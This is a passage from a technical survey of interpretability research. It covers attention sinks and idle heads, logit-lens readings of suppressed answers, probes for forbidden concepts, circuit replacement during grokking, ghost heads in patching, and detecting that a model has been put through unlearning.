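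Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm the result without a planted pathway to switch off. Clamping can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the measured loss. The natural ranges come from the same templated prompts as the patches, so a neuron outside its range on these sentences might take the same value on other text. The test would then have found a mechanism that the model uses elsewhere, which is still a reason not to cite the patch as evidence about subject–verb agreement.

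### What the positive control can miss

The near-absence of high scores in the other models is informative only if the test can detect hidden pathways when they exist. Liu and Chen checked this with a positive control, applying the same cut-off of 1 to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The test flagged 80% to 94% of these successes in the silent, hijack and distributed families, but at most 2.6% in the in-range family.

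So the results make it unlikely that standard patches on these tasks often succeed by driving single downstream MLP neurons far out of range, but they provide almost no evidence against pathways made of unnatural combinations, partly because of the cut-off. On GPT-2's agreement task, range clamping ranked in-range cases well, with an AUC of 0.94, but only 1.5% of them scored above the cut-off of 1. A ranking can be useful when a researcher knows that both kinds of success are present, without showing whether an unmodified model contains any hidden pathways.

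The test also covers only part of each model. It clamps MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss a pathway that works through attention or at another position. For Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, it includes only every second MLP layer after the patch. The direction Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP changes where the name movers attend, and the clamp doesn't block that route. The low rate on GPT-2's name-completion task therefore doesn't contradict their result.

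Planted pathways also can't show how common natural ones are, because Liu and Chen chose their number, strength and thresholds. The benchmark therefore can't settle the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues over the evidence from real models. It shows that DAS will often use an easy hidden route if one exists, but the unmodified models only partly test whether training commonly leaves such routes in ordinary models.

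## Idle heads and suppressed answers in an ordinary run

Researchers find backup heads and hidden pathways by ablating or patching parts of a model, but an undisturbed transformer also has discarded paths. Some attention heads do almost nothing until a particular pattern appears in the text, and some answers become more likely in the middle layers but end up ranked below another token in the final output.

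### Heads that park on the first token

A head with nothing relevant to attend to often puts nearly all its attention on the marker at the start of the sequence. Researchers call such a position an *attention sink*. To see why parking there makes the head's output small, let vⱼ be the value vector of token j, which holds what the head would copy from that token, and let αⱼ be the attention the token receives. The head writes

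output = Wₒ (α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₜvₜ)

where Wₒ is a fixed matrix. In trained models, the marker's value vector v₀ tends to be much shorter than the others. Suppose it has length 0.1 and every other value vector has length 2. If the head puts 97% of its attention on the marker, the sum has a length of at most 0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 2 ≈ 0.16. If it puts 90% on one ordinary token instead, the length is at least 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6.

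*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) calls a head *active* on tokens where it adds a lot to the residual stream and *dormant* where it adds little. In a one-layer transformer, attention to the marker grew during training while the marker's value vector shrank. Both trends continued after the model had learned its task almost completely.

The marker comes first and can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same in every text. A head that attends almost entirely to the marker therefore adds nearly the same small vector each time. Later layers may use that vector as a constant offset, but it carries almost no information about the text.

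*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) explains why a head needs a token to attend to when it is idle. In the paper's task, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger position and zero everywhere else. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one. The paper proves that softmax attention can solve this task only by concentrating on a stable anchor when the trigger is absent, and one-layer models trained on the task put nearly all their attention on the first token. The proof covers only this synthetic task, but the paper also describes a head that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

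### Induction heads on repeated text

Induction heads continue repeated sequences, so they are easy to trigger in a test. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, examined attention patterns in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B. On ordinary text, three of GPT-2's induction heads (5.1, 7.2 and 8.1) put between 79% and 97% of their attention on the start marker. Li then gave the models a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact copy. Induction heads kept attending to the start marker during the first sequence. During the copy, their attention to the matching place in the first sequence reached 84% to 93%.

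Li also calculated how much each attention pattern could amplify differences between positions if the model applied it repeatedly. The measure, called the Kreiss constant, is 1 when there is no amplification. For GPT-2's induction heads, it rose from 1.0–1.6 on ordinary text to 2.0–2.8 on repeated text. Heads that attend to the previous token, which are active on any text, showed no such rise. In all three models, stronger induction heads tended to show larger increases, though the correlation was only 0.18 in Llama.

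An attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not how much its output matters, and none of the measures Li tried could predict which heads the models depend on. But together with the short value vector, the result suggests that a parked induction head has little active influence when the text has no repetition. The head can still copy, and a different text is enough to make it do so, whereas a backup head's latent influence appears only after some other part of the model changes.

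### Are parked heads dispensable?

Removing parked heads barely changed MMLU accuracy in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, as we would expect if they write almost nothing. But this result comes from ablating heads one at a time, so self-repair may have hidden part of their effect.

High attention to a sink also doesn't prove that a head is useless. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) examined models that process audio and video as well as text. Among heads that gave the sink similar amounts of attention, removing some improved performance and removing others harmed it. The sink's value vectors were short overall but not equally small in every dimension, so a head that attends mostly to the sink may still write something that the model uses. Conversely, a score based only on the first token can miss idle heads, because punctuation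 can also act as a sink, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out.

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, argues that heads parked on the first token can be wasted capacity. In four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, between 31% and 44% of heads gave most of their attention to that token. BLOOM uses ALiBi, a positional method that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, at a different rate for each head. Schallon attributes this collapse to the steepest penalties. But by the paper's formula, the collapsed heads mostly have the weakest penalties, which would make the distant first token easier to attend to.

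The repair doesn't depend on that explanation. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Schallon gave the collapsed heads new random weights for computing attention and values, set their output weights to zero so they would not disturb the model at first, and trained only those heads. The number of heads classed as healthy rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Training the collapsed heads without new random weights revived none of them.

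"Healthy" mainly means that the head gives the first token no more than half of its attention, not that the head is useful. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on twelve other prompts. A version trained on web text improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on held-out web text but also got worse on the twelve prompts. So the revived heads can learn, but the procedure replaces their old weights, so the experiment does not show what the collapsed heads could do. It shows that the architecture has unused capacity, not that an old computation has latent influence.

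### Reading the layers before the last

A parked head writes little. An overruled answer, by contrast, can have strong support in the residual stream partway through the model. Researchers usually look for it with the logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. If zₗ is the stream after layer l and U is the unembedding, the lens computes

logitsₗ = U · norm(zₗ)

where norm is the model's final normalisation. A high score for "Paris" at layer 20 means that the stream already points in the direction that the unembedding reads as "Paris".

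The lens can be wrong because later layers may still transform the state before it reaches the unembedding. A *tuned lens* corrects for this by fitting a separate linear map from each layer's state to the final state, without using the right answers. A high score may also reflect only the type of answer. If every city scores highly, a high score for Paris doesn't show that the model has selected Paris in particular.

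A small coding error can change a study's conclusions. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) report that the first version of their study normalised the final state a second time after the software had already done so. The top token reconstructed from that state matched the model's own in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after a single normalisation. The first version claimed that strengthening the right answer almost never changed what Qwen2.5-3B selected. In the revised version, strengthening the right answer corrected the first token in 90.7% of that model's failures, though they had also changed the prompts and the set of failures.

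### Answers raised and then lowered

A list question has several right answers, and a model should give each only once. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the cases where all three answers were correct, and applied the unembedding to the output of each attention and MLP layer just before each answer.

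In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject, such as the country, to the final position. From the middle layers onward, MLPs promote all three answers, including any the model has already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention and MLPs suppress the earlier answers. For example, if the model has listed Beijing and is about to list Shanghai, it promotes both cities and then suppresses Beijing.

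Yan and Jia used two further methods to find where the suppression comes from. *Token Lens* sums what a layer's attention heads copy from chosen tokens and applies the unembedding to that sum alone. In the late layers, what the heads copy from an earlier answer lowers that answer's logit, as copy suppression in GPT-2 small would. The other method blocks attention from the final position to the earlier answers in every layer and compares the MLP outputs with and without the block. With access to the earlier answers, late MLP layers lower the logits of those answers and raise the logits of the ones still to come.

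At the first answer step, the MLPs promote the second and third answers even though none of the three answers is in the prompt yet, so the lens can't simply be picking up words from the text. The support for a suppressed answer also affects the logits, even when it doesn't change the top-ranked token. For example, the earlier promotion of Beijing still counts towards its final score, so the suppression has to outweigh it.

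Yan and Jia acknowledge that the lens is less reliable in early layers and that they used only one prompt template for each combination of model and dataset. They also kept only correct lists, so the results don't show what happens when a model repeats itself or gives a false answer.

### Answers that are readable but not given

To study wrong answers, Ruscio and Thompson asked eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models (1 to 8 billion parameters) 500 factual questions each and looked at the first token of each answer. A question counted as a failure if the right token didn't rank first among tokens containing letters or digits. They called a failure *readable* if the right token outscored up to eight decoys in the middle layers. They used answers to other questions of the same kind as decoys, because a high score may reflect only the type of answer.

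They applied this test with three readers and a control. The trained probe learned to distinguish right answers from decoys. The control had the same design and training data, but its labels marked a random candidate as correct.

| Reader | Readable failures, range across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe with random labels | 10–15% |
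| All three real readers agree | 10–16% |

With eight decoys, guessing would be right 1 time in 9, or 11%, close to the random-label probe's score. All three real readers do better, but they often differ in which failures they can read. Ruscio and Thompson therefore describe an answer as readable by a particular reader, not as something the model knows.

To test whether the readable signal affects the output, they removed the right answer's direction from the stream at the layer where the logit lens read it most strongly. In 60 readable failures per model, this lowered the right token's final logit relative to the strongest competing token's by an average of 1.4 to 3.5. Removing an equal amount along a random direction changed this difference by less than 0.1. They caution that repeated questions may have caused some errors in selecting these failures and layers, but they found similar drops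 in five Qwen3 models after fixing the problem.

So the signal affects the output, but not enough to give the right answer the highest score. The unembedding converts the removed direction into a higher score for the right answer, so removing it will lower that score unless a later layer would have erased the direction anyway or makes up for the loss. The drop therefore shows that the signal survives to the output, but not that any later component uses it.

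Answers that the logit lens could read were also no closer to being given. Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support in the final state to the median level in successful answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of all failures, but in only 75% to 87% of the readable ones. Among failures in which the right token had trailed by about the same amount, the readable ones recovered less often than the unreadable ones in all eight models, although the difference was clear in only five. Getting the first token right often wasn't enough, since only 31% to 38% of the failures then led to a correct full answer.

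An answer can lose without any component suppressing it, because another answer may have more support. Ruscio and Thompson studied cases where a model failed on one phrasing of a question but succeeded on another. They copied the state entering roughly the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing one. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. Much of the difference between success and failure therefore exists before the late layers, where Yan and Jia found suppression.

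### The white bear study

Sometimes the prompt itself tells the model to leave something out. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether such an instruction removes the unwanted concept from the model's activations. The title refers to a finding in psychology that telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of it more.

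The researchers tested 17 concepts in 136 contexts, with five versions of each prompt. For example, "Describe an arctic environment" appeared alone, with a request to include a white bear, with an instruction not to mention a white bear, with an instruction not to allude to a large white arctic mammal, and with an instruction not to mention flowers. They trained linear probes for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish text containing a concept from similar text without it.

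The table shows Ramnauth and Scassellati's average probe scores for activations at the tokens associated with the concept. A score near 1 means the probe detects the concept. Layer 0 is the token embeddings, before any head or MLP has run.

| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 12 | 0.140 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
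| 20 | 0.237 | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

The forbidden concept remains readable throughout the model, though usually a little less readable than when the prompt requests it. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore don't claim the full white bear effect, in which forbidding a concept would make it *more* readable than requesting it.

To separate disobedience from hidden activity, the researchers excluded outputs that named the forbidden concept, which left 375 of 408 outputs for direct prohibitions. They report that these prohibitions reduced explicit mentions to zero, but the exclusion rule guarantees that result. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the true rate was 8%, only slightly below the 10% for prompts that didn't mention the concept. Because the model seldom named the concept without an instruction, there may have been no plan to suppress in most cases.

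### Is the probe reading the prompt?

The instruction "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", as does the version that requests them, so the two score the same at layer 0. The words alone produce a score of 0.802 there, before the model has done any computation that could represent or suppress a plan. Later layers raise the score to at most 0.883.

Averaging over all tokens doesn't solve the problem, because the average includes the concept's own tokens. Reading only the last token at layer 3 gives 0.667 for the forbidden concept, 0.366 for the requested one and 0.389 for the absent one, but the difference could come from how recently the concept appeared. In the example prompts, the prohibition ends with the concept, while the request ends with "in the description".

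Some prompts forbid a concept by describing it instead of naming it, and the probe still detects the concept in Llama, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. This rules out simple word matching, but a probe could still detect "white bear" from the description "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The study has no matching prompt that requests the description, so it can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of forbidding it.

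The output text is the only evidence of an effect beyond the activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how close each output was in meaning to the target concept. The average similarity was 0.273 when the concept was absent from the prompt and 0.285 when the prompt forbade it, but 0.297 when the prompt forbade an unrelated concept, such as flowers. The exclusion rule may explain part of the higher score for unrelated concepts, because outputs that named the target stayed in that condition. Even so, the small increase over the absent condition isn't good evidence that the forbidden concept leaked into the text.

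Several controls could help to identify what the probe detects:

| Control | What it tests | In the white bear study |
|---|---|---|
| Request the concept instead of forbidding it | How much of the score comes from the prompt's content | Run for the name, not for the description |
| Forbid an unrelated concept | Whether any prohibition has the same effect | Reported for attention and output text |
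| Train the probe on random labels | Whether the probe can score well without a real signal | Not reported |
| Change activations along the probe's direction | Whether the model uses what the probe detects | Not run |

A random-label probe wouldn't show whether the original probe is reading the prompt, because words in the prompt are a real signal. Ruscio and Thompson's questions don't normally contain the answer, so their probe is less able to read it from the prompt. The most useful control missing from the white bear study is an intervention, and Ramnauth and Scassellati say that their results don't establish a causal role for the readable concept.

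Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, ran this kind of test on a transformer trained to solve Sudoku. Their probes could read which digits were already in each row, column and box. On 300 boards, they edited the model's state along three probe directions to mark the digit it was about to place as already present in the target cell's row, column and box. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. With edits at layers 3 and 4, the new prediction was still a valid move on the original board about three quarters of the time, which suggests that the edits hadn't simply scrambled the state.

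A similar test for the white bear would remove the concept's direction while the model writes its answer. If the model then named the bear more often, the readable concept was probably helping it follow the instruction. If bear-related content became rarer, the concept was probably making that content more likely. If nothing changed, that would suggest the probe had found information the model wasn't using, although removing a single direction might leave other copies of that information in place.

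## Circuits replaced during training

Training can replace one circuit for producing an answer with another, and the old circuit may survive in the final weights. Researchers have studied this most closely in *grokking*, where a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The architecture and training data stay the same throughout.

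### From a lookup table to rotations

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get the other pairs right.

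The final network treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds numbers by adding rotations. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then finds a + b in three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
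3. The output matrices give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over several frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but at any single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. This network uses five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For an answer that is off by 8, the cosine is 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If the five cosines are added with equal weight, this wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right one scores 5. A weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits.

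### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could split the logits at every earlier checkpoint into an old and a new part. *Restricted loss* is the prediction error with only the new solution's terms at the key frequencies, so it measures how well that solution works alone. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training examples with the key frequencies removed. A lookup table should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should barely harm it.

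| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The new circuit therefore forms long before the network's answers to new pairs improve. Nanda and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that removes what is left of the memorising solution. Until then, the old solution still makes the network's answers to new pairs worse.

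Some activity outside the key frequencies remains after cleanup. Setting it to zero in the final logits lowers the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so it still affects the output. But both losses are tiny, and the activity could be imprecision in the new circuit rather than a remnant of the old one. The rise in excluded loss also suggests that what remains of the lookup table no longer predicts even the training examples well.

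### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why training abandons a solution that already fits every training example. The paper calls a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm (the length of the vector of all its weights). Larger logits reduce the prediction error a little further, but weight decay penalises the norm they require. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one. The switch is delayed because the generalising circuit is slower to learn.

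This doesn't settle whether the old circuit disappears completely. In a simple ReLU network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by s^κ. A circuit that needs norm P at full strength therefore needs w^(1/κ) × P at strength w. Suppose P is 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one, and the two use separate weights. If their strengths must add up to 1 to fit the training data, the weight-decay cost is proportional to

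w_gen^(2/κ) × 1² + w_mem^(2/κ) × 2²

| Generalising strength | Memorising strength | Cost, κ = 1 | Cost, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The optimal solution keeps the memorising circuit at a fifth of full strength indefinitely when κ = 1, but uses only the generalising circuit when κ = 3. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible in their simplified model, so efficiency alone can't predict whether any of the memorising circuit remains.

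Efficiency also depends on the amount of training data. The generalising circuit works on additional examples without change, while the memorising circuit has to store each one. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues checked this with networks that could only memorise because their training labels were random. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logit, while networks that relied on the generalising circuit did not.

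Near the critical size, replacement can be partial. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy on new pairs, a result called *semi-grokking*. One of these ended at 83%. Another run, with 1,532 pairs, stayed near 55% for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%. Many of the partial cases may therefore be slow replacements that the researchers stopped too early, as they suspect.

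Replacement can also go backwards. When Varma and colleagues took a network trained on all the pairs and continued training it on a small enough subset, its accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. With subsets of intermediate size, accuracy fell only partway. They call this loss of accuracy *ungrokking*. Accuracy alone can't show that the generalising circuit is gone, since fine-tuning and unlearning can hide an ability without deleting it.

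A network's training history also affects how much data it needs. Ungrokked networks kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach that level.

How much of the memorising circuit is left is hard to measure because no one has worked out its algorithm. Varma and colleagues define its contribution as everything in the logits that the rotation algorithm doesn't account for, and warn that this tends to underestimate it. In one run, this remainder had stopped supporting the right answers by about epoch 4,000, but the loss on new pairs continued to fall. They think this is because the memorising circuit's wrong answers to those pairs were still fading, which would mean the circuit kept affecting the output after it had stopped being useful.

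### Neurons that fade slowly

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) followed individual neurons through the same kind of transition. Their main network was a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, not a transformer. Each input was a string of 40 values, all +1 or −1, and the network had to learn that the answer was the product of the values at three particular positions.

To find which neurons mattered, they kept removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. In each of five runs, six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce the network's predictions after grokking. The weights of these neurons had been about as large as those of the others until shortly before the transition, then grew rapidly while the others' weights shrank slowly.

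For a while, the displaced neurons still have sizeable weights, although deleting them changes none of the tested predictions. Those predictions are only plus or minus, so the neurons may still affect how far an output is from zero. Their weights are a measurable trace, but the size of the weights doesn't show whether the neurons still hold any of the old solution.

The old solution sometimes does more than memorise. When Merrill and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition, it could answer some new pairs before grokking, apparently because it had learned that a + b equals b + a. A later circuit may keep that part of the old solution.

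### Newer evidence on grokking

Recent studies support a link between the delay and the size of the weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) finds that weight decay shrinks the norm roughly exponentially. If the norm starts at V_mem after memorisation and shrinks at rate r, it reaches the lower value V_post after a time of

(1/r) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

A network with a larger memorising norm should therefore take longer to generalise. For modulus 97, multiplication had a memorising norm of about 9,600 and a delay of 3,320, while addition had a norm of about 3,900 and a delay of 960. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits 297 runs and finds that the time at which generalisation begins scales as weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling weight decay makes it begin about 36% sooner.

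But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay, while the weights were growing. Varma and colleagues had already called such cases the biggest limitation of their account, and suggested that gradient descent itself may also favour the generalising circuit. Networks trained without weight decay would be a good place to look for remnants of the old circuit, because no explicit penalty shrinks it.

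Networks can also lose generalisation after gaining it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports this in networks trained without weight decay, after very long training on the original dataset. Ungrokking, by contrast, requires a smaller dataset. The collapsed networks could be returning to their old solution or failing in a new way, and the loss of accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

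The old and new solutions may not be separate circuits at all. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) compares the last checkpoint that had memorised but generalised poorly with the first that generalised reliably. If an MLP had stored the training examples and attention had later taken over the task, the MLP should have mattered most during memorisation. The measurements showed the reverse, and all three paths examined became more useful for generalisation. The paper concludes that the network recodes its information into Fourier form across its existing parts. If so, training may have overwritten the old circuit in place, leaving no separate components to find.

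Even a late jump in accuracy doesn't prove that a generalising circuit has taken over. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports such jumps without the expected circuit, though only in transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers.

### Reuse when in-context learning fades

*In-context learning* means using examples in the prompt to solve a task without changing any weights. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer that learned to do this and later stopped. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to label the third image.

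At first, the model found the matching image in the prompt and copied its label. Later, it used the label it had learned for the third image, found that label in the prompt and copied it. To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. The early model gave the swapped label, while the final model gave the one it had learned in training.

Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which find a label and copy it to the output. The first-layer heads initially attend to the previous token, so that each label carries information about the image before it. Later, they attend to their own token instead.

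Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints of the same run. When they gave earlier checkpoints the final second layer and unembedding, the models behaved almost as before, except very early in training. When they fixed the embedding and first layer at an earlier checkpoint, the model kept that checkpoint's strategy, even with later weights in the second layer.

The current strategy depends on the second layer, so that layer is not a remnant. The discarded part is the first layer's attention to the previous token. The final model's second layer can still support in-context learning if an experimenter restores the first layer's old weights from a saved checkpoint. This shows that the second layer is compatible with the old strategy, but not that the final model still contains that strategy.

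Further training tests latent influence more directly. Singh and colleagues trained models on data that only in-context learning could solve. A model trained from scratch made little progress for a long time, but one with its second layer and unembedding fixed at their final values from the original run learned quickly. This could mean the earlier strategy had left something useful behind.

They therefore trained another model on data that in-context learning could not solve. Its second-layer weights, taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences, also enabled in-context learning, so weights can be reusable without ever having been used for the old strategy. Weights from later in this run did not help, whereas the final weights from the original run did. That difference might be due to the original model's history or to its training data, which had allowed in-context learning throughout.

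The reused part can also be the first layer. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. With an intermediate number of processes, the model first learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also worked for new processes. It later switched to identifying which training process had produced the sequence and recalling the memorised probabilities. First-layer attention to the previous state was high in both phases, while the second layer changed from finding earlier occurrences of the current state to gathering information from across the sequence.

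### Ghost heads

*Ghost Heads Across Training* looks for changes of this kind in OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It examines how a model goes from finding a right answer at least once in 32 attempts to giving it on the first. An answer with a 10% chance per attempt has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts. But *greedy* decoding, which always picks the most likely token, won't choose it if another answer is more likely.

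The study uses two forms of activation patching, one based on greedy output and the other on the full output distribution. They agree on most components, except for *ghost heads*, which show high recovery under greedy patching but have almost no effect on the distribution. These heads peak whenever the training objective shifts and decline within each training phase. The way the two measures work suggests a simpler explanation for this pattern than remnants of the previous phase's circuits.

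Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one right and one wrong, and we patch a head's output from a clean run into a corrupted run. Greedy recovery measures whether the right token then has the higher probability, and distributional recovery measures how much of its lost probability the patch restores. The table shows two invented cases.

| Head | Right token, clean run | Corrupted run | After patching | Greedy recovery | Distributional recovery |
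|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 49% | 51% | Full | 2/46 = 4% |
| Y | 95% | 10% | 45% | None | 35/85 = 41% |

Head X looks decisive under greedy patching because the two tokens were almost tied, so a tiny change reversed their order. Head Y restores far more probability but still leaves the wrong token ranked first. A head can therefore count as a ghost head because the model's margin between the two tokens is small on the prompts, regardless of what the head did earlier in training.

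This could also explain the timing, without requiring that any circuit survived. If a change in training leaves many answers close to a tie, small effects will reverse more of them, and the number of ghost heads will rise. As training continues and the margins widen, the number will fall again.

RL-Zero, a reinforcement-learning phase, is an exception to this pattern because it changes the training objective but doesn't bring ghost heads back. Two other tests suggest that it shifts the whole model diffusely instead of reorganising particular circuits. The earlier phases may not strictly differ in objective, because *Olmo 3* (2025) defines the stages of base training by their data and learning-rate schedule.

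Other patching choices can also change which heads seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examined how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a later year. Corrupting the prompt with random noise identified mostly different heads than replacing its tokens did.

To link a ghost head to an old circuit, researchers would need to show that the head did a specific job before the shift and still does some of it afterwards. They would also need to compare prompts with similar margins, to rule out near-ties as the cause of the difference.

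## Knowledge and abilities suppressed by later training

The circuits in the grokking experiments replaced one another during the original training. Developers also retrain finished models to remove particular knowledge or to teach a new skill, which can make an earlier ability disappear. In both cases the model stops giving certain answers, but whatever produced them may still be in its weights.

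### Detecting that a model has unlearned something

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove chosen knowledge and leave everything else intact. The surest way is to train a new model without the unwanted data, which costs too much for large models. Developers therefore adjust the existing model to minimise

forget loss + γ × retain loss

The forget loss is computed on texts about the unwanted knowledge, the retain loss protects performance on other texts, and γ sets the balance between them.

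Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, asked whether an outsider could tell that a model had gone through this. They worked with Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B, and the knowledge to be removed was the hazardous biology and cybersecurity covered by WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used two methods:

- RMU changes activations. When the model reads a forget text x, training pushes a middle layer's activation M(x) towards a fixed random vector v, scaled by a constant c, by minimising ‖M(x) − c·v‖².
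- NPO changes probabilities. It treats forget texts as examples of bad answers and trains the model to make them less likely than the original model did.

RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions from 65% to 31%, and NPO lowered it to 25%, which is the level of guessing. NPO also lowered Yi-34B's accuracy on the general exam MMLU from 72% to 42%, while RMU lowered it only to 71%.

For each model, Chen and colleagues then trained two classifiers to distinguish the original's responses from the unlearned version's. One took the response text as input, and the other took the *pre-logit activations*, which are the residual stream after the final normalisation and just before the unembedding. Half the training questions came from WMDP and half from MMLU. The test set contained new questions from both, plus general chat prompts from UltraChat. Guessing would be right half the time.

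| Model after RMU | Text, WMDP | Text, MMLU | Text, UltraChat | Activations, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% | 50% | 99–100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 68% | 99–100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% | 65% | 98–99% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% | 100% |

RMU can be detected from a model's text on hazardous topics, because unlearned models often write nonsense there. On unrelated prompts, it can be detected from Zephyr's activations but not from its text.

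After NPO, the text alone was enough for 99% to 100% accuracy on every model and set of prompts. NPO had visibly broken some of the models, which makes this result less impressive. When Chen and colleagues gave the NPO version of Yi-34B an ordinary exam question, it produced a string of meaningless reserved tokens.

To locate RMU's trace, they also projected activations onto the direction of greatest variation. The two versions of a model differed along this direction in the layers that RMU had edited, such as layer 7 in Zephyr and layers 13 to 15 in Yi-34B, but not in the final activations. The classifier could still tell the versions apart from those final activations, so the change does reach the end of the model, but in a more complicated form.

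### A fingerprint of the procedure

None of this shows that the hazardous knowledge is still in the model. If we applied RMU to a model that had never learned it, training would still push the model's activations on those texts towards the random vector, and a classifier could presumably still detect the change. That trace would be a *fingerprint* of the unlearning procedure, not a *remnant*, which would be part of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

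The classifiers' behaviour is consistent with knowledge removal leaving a fingerprint in a model's responses. When Chen and colleagues trained the text classifiers only on responses to hazardous prompts, accuracy on unrelated prompts dropped to between 52% and 61% for the three models they report. The nonsense on hazardous topics is therefore a different signal from the subtler changes in responses to prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge.

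Some activation classifiers also worked on models they had not seen in training. The one trained on Zephyr identified RMU in Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B with 99% accuracy, but the one trained on Llama was close to guessing on all the others. Because all four models had unlearned the same material, even successful transfer doesn't show whether a classifier recognises RMU or the loss of these particular topics. Using RMU to remove something harmless could separate the two. Training the original model further on ordinary text would also help, since a classifier that flagged that model too would only be detecting that it had been trained further.

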